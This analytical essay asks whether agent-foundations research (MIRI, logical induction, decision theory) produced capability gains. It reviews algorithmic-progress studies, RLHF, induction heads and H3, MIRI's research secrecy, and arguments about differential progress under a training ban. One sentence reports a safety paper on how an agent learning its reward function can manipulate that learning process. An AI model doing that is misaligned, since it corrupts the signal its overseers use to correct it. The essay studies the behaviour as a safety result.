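Several teams have tried to separate the contribution of ideas from that of computing power. They usually measure how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older method's performance. If the older method needed 100 units and the newer one needs 10, the gain is tenfold.

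An earlier study estimated that algorithmic improvements made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers with individual improvements removed, and compared them with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that transformers replaced. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch to transformers, gave a factor of 21.7, but the complete modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

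At a harder performance target, which takes more computation to reach, the transformer's advantage grew to a factor of 29. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and added an estimate for a second change, in how to divide a larger budget between network size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had recommended putting most of it into a larger network. With 100 times the computation, their rule makes the network about 29 times larger and the training data 3.5 times larger. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow equally, each by a factor of 10.

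| Change | Estimated gain by 2023 | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Balancing network size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total is very uncertain because the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate extrapolates the LSTM trend over about five orders of magnitude of computation. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have improved the LSTM. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a total of 6,930 from the same study, so the figure has apparently halved between versions.

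If the gain from transformers really grows with scale, a company can appear to make steady algorithmic progress just by buying more computers. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. This supports Sutton's bitter lesson, since the most valuable idea was the one that made better use of growing computation. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found ideas that work at large scale because they were scaling up, and might have found others if computing power had stayed fixed.

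### Estimates from benchmarks and from data

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead of new training runs. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, by assuming that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. They then fitted the equation

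capability = k × ln(training computation) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of Llama models, in which Meta had used the same recipe at different sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

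The three Llama families gave such different values of k that the plausible range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement. The method also assumes that an innovation helps equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. It can't identify which innovations produced the gain, though Ho and colleagues think reasoning models probably explain why capabilities grew faster after 2024.

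Better data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired model designs published from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same period. They trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs 3.7 times. The two gains were largely independent.

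Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly matters. Small networks can store little, so they benefit more from careful data selection. Many design improvements, such as DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections, prevent large training runs from failing rather than save computation at small scale.

Ho has since guessed that efficiency improves tenfold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he calls attention to how strange this rate is, since it implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. He thinks the gap is partly explained by better data and by some ideas helping more at larger scales, but he isn't sure they account for all of it.

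### Ideas that were not about agents

All of these studies find that ideas mattered, but the ideas they identify did not come from a theory of agency. The transformer's inventors wanted to translate sentences without processing the words one at a time. DeepMind's researchers found the balance between network size and amount of data by training over 400 models and fitting curves to the results. People improved the training data by filtering it in different ways and checking which version trained a better model. None of this work required a view on what an agent is or how it should reason.

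The estimates have a gap where theories of agency would be most likely to matter. Gundlach and colleagues leave out reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in computation in the main training stage. Patel and Han also say that much of the last two years' progress came from reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek's report covers the reinforcement learning stage, and the only theory of agency in it is reinforcement learning itself.

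### Human feedback

Research done for alignment can improve capabilities, and the clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train agents on goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score r that predicts these choices:

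probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the agent to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 its researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT followed at the end of that year. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts instruction tuning and human feedback together as one of at least four paradigm changes in language models since 2018.

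Christiano took a more modest view in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He defended the work but thought it had mattered little commercially until then, because training models to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well. He expected human feedback to become more important, but also thought it increasingly certain that others would have developed it anyway. He had a stake in the question, since critics said the research had sped up AI. His claim that others would have developed the method is plausible, because researchers had trained agents on human judgements before 2017. It reduces the credit due to alignment research, but companies did deploy the method.

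DeepSeek no longer uses the original version. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, V4 itself judges answers against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains its judging and answering together. This requires only a small set of human ratings.

### Induction heads and H3

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, is a smaller case. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Potter".

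Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) to improve state space models, a type of recurrent network that handled long sequences efficiently but modelled language badly. They tested these networks on two artificial tasks, one of which required the copying that induction heads do. The networks had trouble recalling earlier tokens and comparing tokens, so the team designed a layer, H3, that could do both. It matched attention on the artificial tasks and came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity on ordinary text. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer by 1 point.

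Dao and Albert Gu then simplified the H3 design in Mamba, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models of 2026 combine Mamba layers with a transformer. The designers learned from the interpretability finding what their network was missing, but the finding is only one step in this history, since state space models already existed and the second artificial task was older.

Both lines of research began with the kind of network that companies were already training. Human feedback added a training signal, and induction heads suggested a test that researchers could run quickly on a small network. Researchers could soon measure whether either one helped, as they could with the older theories of agency that succeeded. They also worked at or near the companies that could use the results. Agent foundations mostly studies ideal reasoners, so even when a theorem is correct, an engineer still has to work out which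 part of a real network it applies to and what to measure.

### Methods nobody has published

DeepSeek's report can't show what closed laboratories do. *K2-Horizon* describes a test in which models looked for errors in mathematics papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the errors, and GLM-5.3, the best open model, found 51.5%. More computation or better data could explain the difference, but so could methods that OpenAI keeps to itself. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that companies can keep algorithmic innovations secret. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that even companies that release their weights often withhold the training data and other components.

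*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that proprietary techniques matter as much as shared advances in making smaller models efficient, but less in advancing the frontier. An unpublished method based on agent foundations could exist, but it would be an exception to the pattern in the open models, whose parts all have other origins.

On the public evidence about deployed models, agent foundations therefore gets no uptake grade. Human feedback gets grade 4, because OpenAI deployed it in ChatGPT after people had preferred the outputs of a model trained with it to those of a much larger model. Interpretability gets grade 3 for H3, and arguably grade 4 if Mamba, which built on H3, counts.

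## What researchers said and withheld, and what the public record can miss

Someone could also have had a capability insight and kept it private, so that it never appeared in a published model or paper. The theorists are the people most likely to know of such an insight, and several have written about what they withheld and why. Their testimony has predictable biases. Someone who thinks a result is dangerous has a reason not to mention it, and someone who has spent years on a subject may overestimate its dangers. Organizations that depend on donations have a reason to make their research sound promising, so their admissions of failure deserve more weight than their claims of success.

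### Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its research

In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless its staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The results came largely from a programme it had started in 2017 alongside its work on agent foundations. The programme's researchers wrote software to test their ideas and hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand and align. They were not trying to beat machine learning on speed or cost.

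Three of Soares's five reasons for secrecy were unrelated to capabilities: MIRI was in a hurry, outsiders would get little from half-formed ideas, and explaining those ideas took time away from research. For the other two, Soares thought it reasonable to worry that clearer concepts could lead to capability insights, and he reported that researchers with this worry held back from having ideas at all. They thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the ideas would stay private. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues and judge its dangers before publishing it.

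Soares did not know whether success would have this effect, and he offered two comparisons. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of a number between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. It tracks errors without speeding up the calculation, and a theory of alignment like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't pick out the cats in a set of photographs, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If a theory of alignment resembled probability theory, its consequences might take five or ten years to appear, and nobody could foresee them.

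None of this was evidence that MIRI had found a capability insight. In the same update, Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction or functional decision theory, and that the theories weren't meant for them. He also quoted Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, who recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was safe to release, although it involved no practical engineering. Ten years later, the best thing anyone has built from it is a training method that makes small language models more consistent but not more accurate.

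### How the private research turned out

Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the search for an alternative to gradient descent had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue, and he wasn't sure whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. MIRI had received more than $6 million in donations that year, so it had no financial reason to exaggerate the failure. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion in a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, recalled that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced "(essentially) nothing".

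The admission is limited evidence because MIRI was judging whether it had found a better basis for aligned AI, and a project can fail at that and still produce a result useful for capabilities. A group this worried about capabilities would have kept such a result to itself. The failure also doesn't count directly against the agent-foundations agenda, which MIRI pursued in parallel. The same employee called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that those ideas improved any AI system.

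MIRI (2024) says it began retreating from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. In January 2024, it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development. A few months later, MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team. Abram Demski (2024) reported the closure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, after losing his job there.

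Neither reason was that the theory had proved useless or dangerous. Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda MIRI had supported, told Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that MIRI changed course because it thought too little time remained to develop a theory. She expected more time than that. According to the January announcement, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff enough to make them think that people could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further algorithmic advances.

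### Which arguments for the work imply capability gains

Supporters disagree about what the research is for. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, whose title uses another name for MIRI's agenda, Rice and Manheim (2022) collected four arguments from papers, forum posts and conversations. They describe how the research is meant to reduce risk under each argument, and the last column of the table adds what each argument would mean for capabilities.

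| Argument | What it claims | Would success improve capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research teaches people something useful about AI safety | Not necessarily |
| Deconfusion | People need clearer concepts of agency before they can align advanced AI | Possibly, as a side effect |
| Precise specification | A theory can be exact enough for people to build an agent from the ground up | Yes, if the agent is better or cheaper than the alternatives |
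| Prediction | A theory can be exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | Probably, by helping builders choose between designs |

Precise specification has the most direct link to capability. Demski has said he expects people to be able to build agents from the ground up at some point, although Rice and Manheim note that he does not necessarily claim to be working towards it. Even building such an agent would not guarantee a capability insight. If companies had already trained equally strong agents by ordinary methods, the new one might be much easier to trust without performing any better.

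Prediction is a more demanding goal than precise specification. A predictive theory would have to cover every agent, including those nobody understands, while precise specification needs only one agent that people do understand. John Wentworth has said he is working towards prediction, and he compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure by the average behaviour of huge numbers of particles. Statistical mechanics adds no new laws of physics, but without it nobody could calculate much of interest from the particles. A comparable theory of agents would help with safety and would also let a company reject a bad design before paying to train it.

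MIRI's staff have relied mostly on the idea of deconfusion, which Soares defines as reaching the point where people can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example is infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but no longer confuses students. Yudkowsky compares aligning AI without this kind of understanding to planning a Moon landing before anyone has invented calculus. The comparison also supports the worry about capabilities, since calculus is as useful for making a rocket more powerful as for aiming it.

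Critics of the agenda doubt that a theory of agency can be this useful. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to build further layers of theory or engineering on. Daniel Dewey, then at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of MIRI, wrote that work like AIXI didn't seem to have been applicable to real systems, and that precise descriptions of ideal agents might require too much of any practical agent. If these critics are right, the work is too hard to apply to pose much capability risk or to help much with alignment.

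### A blueprint or a standard

Some supporters think people misunderstand MIRI's theorems when they look for them inside AI systems. On this view, nobody should expect an AI to have modules for logical induction and decision theory. Logical induction matters as a standard for good reasoning, and the algorithm matters only as proof that the standard can be met. An aligned AI might meet it with ordinary neural networks, without anything like the market that the algorithm simulates.

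This is a reasonable account of the aims, and it would explain why deployed models contain no trace of the work. But the standard doesn't help engineers much, because they can't measure how close a system comes to meeting it. The prices on any finite number of days don't affect whether a market meets the standard, so no finite test could show whether a trained network does.

The same difficulty came up in an online exchange in 2025. A sceptic argued that researchers study agency by reasoning about idealized superintelligent systems, and he doubted that these ideals were relevant because researchers had persistently failed to connect them to real systems. One researcher replied that he wanted a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Another said he had already made such a prediction. He had expected language models to be fairly good, without further training,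 at in-context learning on data resembling Solomonoff's universal mixture, and they apparently were. He also cited Bloem's experiments with random computation, but admitted that the connection was very loose.

A successful prediction answers part of the sceptic's complaint. But companies had built the language models before anyone made the prediction, and the prediction did not improve them. It also rests on Solomonoff's 1964 work, so it is stronger evidence for universal AI than for the programme MIRI began in 2014.

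### What theorists think about the danger

Wei Dai's early ideas influenced MIRI's decision theory. According to Rice and Manheim, he has argued several times that this kind of research could do net harm by advancing capabilities, and has given that as a reason he stopped working on decision theory.

Soares rejects the common defence that research advancing both alignment and capabilities is acceptable if it advances alignment more. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on at the same time. The other 100 are four projects that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish. Research that completes all 900 of the divisible person-years but brings advanced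 AI forward by two years leaves only 24 years, which is too short for the four long projects.

Soares counts theoretical work on minds and optimization among the long projects, so by his reasoning a theorem that saved AI companies two years could do great harm even if alignment research badly needed it. One critic replied that almost everything people do has some effect on when advanced AI arrives, and asked Soares to estimate the size of that effect. The public record gives no reason to think that agent foundations has brought advanced AI forward by even two months.

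Another participant, apparently Wentworth, expected that without advances in agent foundations, people would build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of. Soares had made a similar point in 2018, noting that evolution produced human intelligence without any model of what it was doing. On this view, lacking a theory of agency makes the systems people build more dangerous but no less capable.

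Kosoy takes a middle position in *AI Alignment Metastrategy*. She accepts that irresponsible developers could turn some theoretical discoveries, though not all, into dangerous capabilities, but thinks they would usually have to work out the practical steps themselves. She also expects the dangers of advances based on solid theory to be more predictable than the dangers of advances that companies find by trial and error. All of these researchers are giving opinions about what theory could do, and none points to a deployed system that their theorems improved.

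Soares argued in 2018 that if existing methods were already close to producing advanced AI, new theory would have little time to influence capabilities. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. By Soares's argument, they had less reason to fear capability insights from theory than if they had expected it to take several decades.

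### Influence through people

Some researchers brought training in theories of agency to the companies that build AI. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Marcus Hutter and then co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Jan Leike also studied under Hutter, worked on the grain-of-truth problem, and went on to DeepMind and OpenAI. Paul Christiano helped invent the reflective oracle in 2015 and led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, which Leike co-authored.

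That last case shows how easily people's careers can be mistaken for evidence that ideas transferred. Two people with a background in theories of ideal agents helped develop a method that later went into ChatGPT. But the method doesn't use reflective oracles or any other result from agent foundations, and it would be the same if nobody had proved those theorems.

These researchers' background may still have affected what they chose to work on. Someone who has studied agents that maximize a reward, for example, may notice sooner than others that the reward itself is the problem. MIRI lists a 2020 paper that Leike, Legg and Laurent Orseau, all then at DeepMind, wrote with Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate. The paper shows how an agent still learning its reward function can manipulate the learning process, and when it can't. This collaboration on safety is a documented link between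 universal AI, MIRI and a leading company.

Counting these researchers' careers as capability insights would also credit every other subject they studied. Companies hire mathematicians for their ability as well as their knowledge, and a gifted student of Hutter's might have become an equally good engineer after a doctorate in physics. To credit the theory, someone would have to identify a design choice that depended on it.

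### How the record could undercount

Secrecy is the most obvious reason the public record might miss a capability insight. MIRI described the research it published in 2020 as unrepresentative of its overall work, and AI companies keep secrets too. But secrecy also makes insights rarer, because engineers can't build on a theorem they haven't seen, and Soares expected MIRI to lose collaborators, outside feedback and donations under its 2018 secrecy policy. A large secret advantage would also be hard to reconcile with how closely the best open models follow the closed ones.

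Delay is a second reason. Soares's estimate of five to ten years fits at least one case, since a decade passed between the reflective oracle and the Google theory that uses it. The programme's newer ideas have had less time. MIRI singled out two of them in 2020. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as dependent on how a situation is divided up, whereas earlier models assumed a fixed boundary. Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the reasoner's hypotheses. Neither could fairly be expected to have appeared in a commercial model by now. Delay is a weaker explanation for the absence of logical induction, which is ten years old.

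The record also comes entirely from a period when anyone with enough money could improve AI by scaling it up. Companies had little reason to search mathematical papers for an uncertain gain when more chips and data gave a fairly reliable one. The theories might have received more attention, and produced more, if scaling had not been an option.

Suppose someone starts out thinking it as likely as not that agent foundations has produced a capability insight. If such an insight would have become public 60% of the time, finding none lowers the probability from 50% to 29%. If secrecy and delay reduce the chance of publicity to 20%, finding none lowers it only to 44%. Secrecy and delay therefore weaken the evidence against an insight, but they are not evidence that one exists.

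### Theory under a ban

MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and Yudkowsky has called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. If such a treaty limited every training run to a fixed amount of computation, companies could no longer improve their models by using more chips, so better ideas would become the main way to improve them. An idea that made training ten times as efficient would be as useful to them as a tenfold increase in the limit.

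Soares thought in 2018 that concepts from alignment research were most likely to improve capabilities if people had many years to develop them in that direction. A lasting ban would provide those years, and theorists might then be among the few people still allowed to work on general agents.

Kosoy's preferred plan starts from roughly this situation. People would stop as much other capability work as possible and develop a mathematical theory of agents until they could propose ways to align them with high confidence. They would leave results with direct capability uses until as late as possible. Then they would run experiments designed to do little harm if the theory was wrong, and make them more ambitious only as earlier ones succeeded. Yudkowsky's stricter proposal, as Kosoy describes it, would stop at least all AI work with capability implications, which could include some of the theory,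 and leave alignment to people with technologically enhanced intelligence.

The main reply to the worry about theory under a ban is that theory has little to build on without experiments. A commenter on Soares's post argued that people who reason from first principles without feedback from reality tend to be badly wrong. The history of older theories of agency supports this. Their builders relied on trials to find out which approximations kept the useful part of an ideal, and a theorist barred from running experiments can't do that.

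The strength of this reply depends on what the ban covers. A limit on large training runs would still allow many small experiments, like those on the mesa-layer and self-predicting agents, which used models far below the frontier. Small experiments would miss some ideas, because the most valuable improvements of the past decade, such as the transformer, seem to have gained most of their advantage at larger scales. A ban on general agents of any size would leave theorists with much less to test. Kosoy's plan restores experiments at a later stage, which would bring back some of the capability risk.

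The kind of theory people worked on would also matter. *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes the search for guarantees about agents that can run on the largest existing computers, as opposed to "theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors". The institute wants proofs about alignment to apply to real systems. A solution would favour simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's learner does, but would let an agent calculate the best plan in a reasonable time. Such an efficient planner could also be a capability insight, whereas another theorem about an uncomputable agent probably would not be. Legislators who wanted to allow theory under a ban would have reason to treat the two differently.

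The testimony doesn't justify raising any grade of uptake. The employee's claim about discussions of agency supports grade 1 for the vocabulary of agent foundations. MIRI's private project gets no grade, because its leaders considered it a failure and outsiders have no design to examine. The careers of Legg, Leike and Christiano also get no grade, because nobody has traced a component of a deployed model to their theoretical work.
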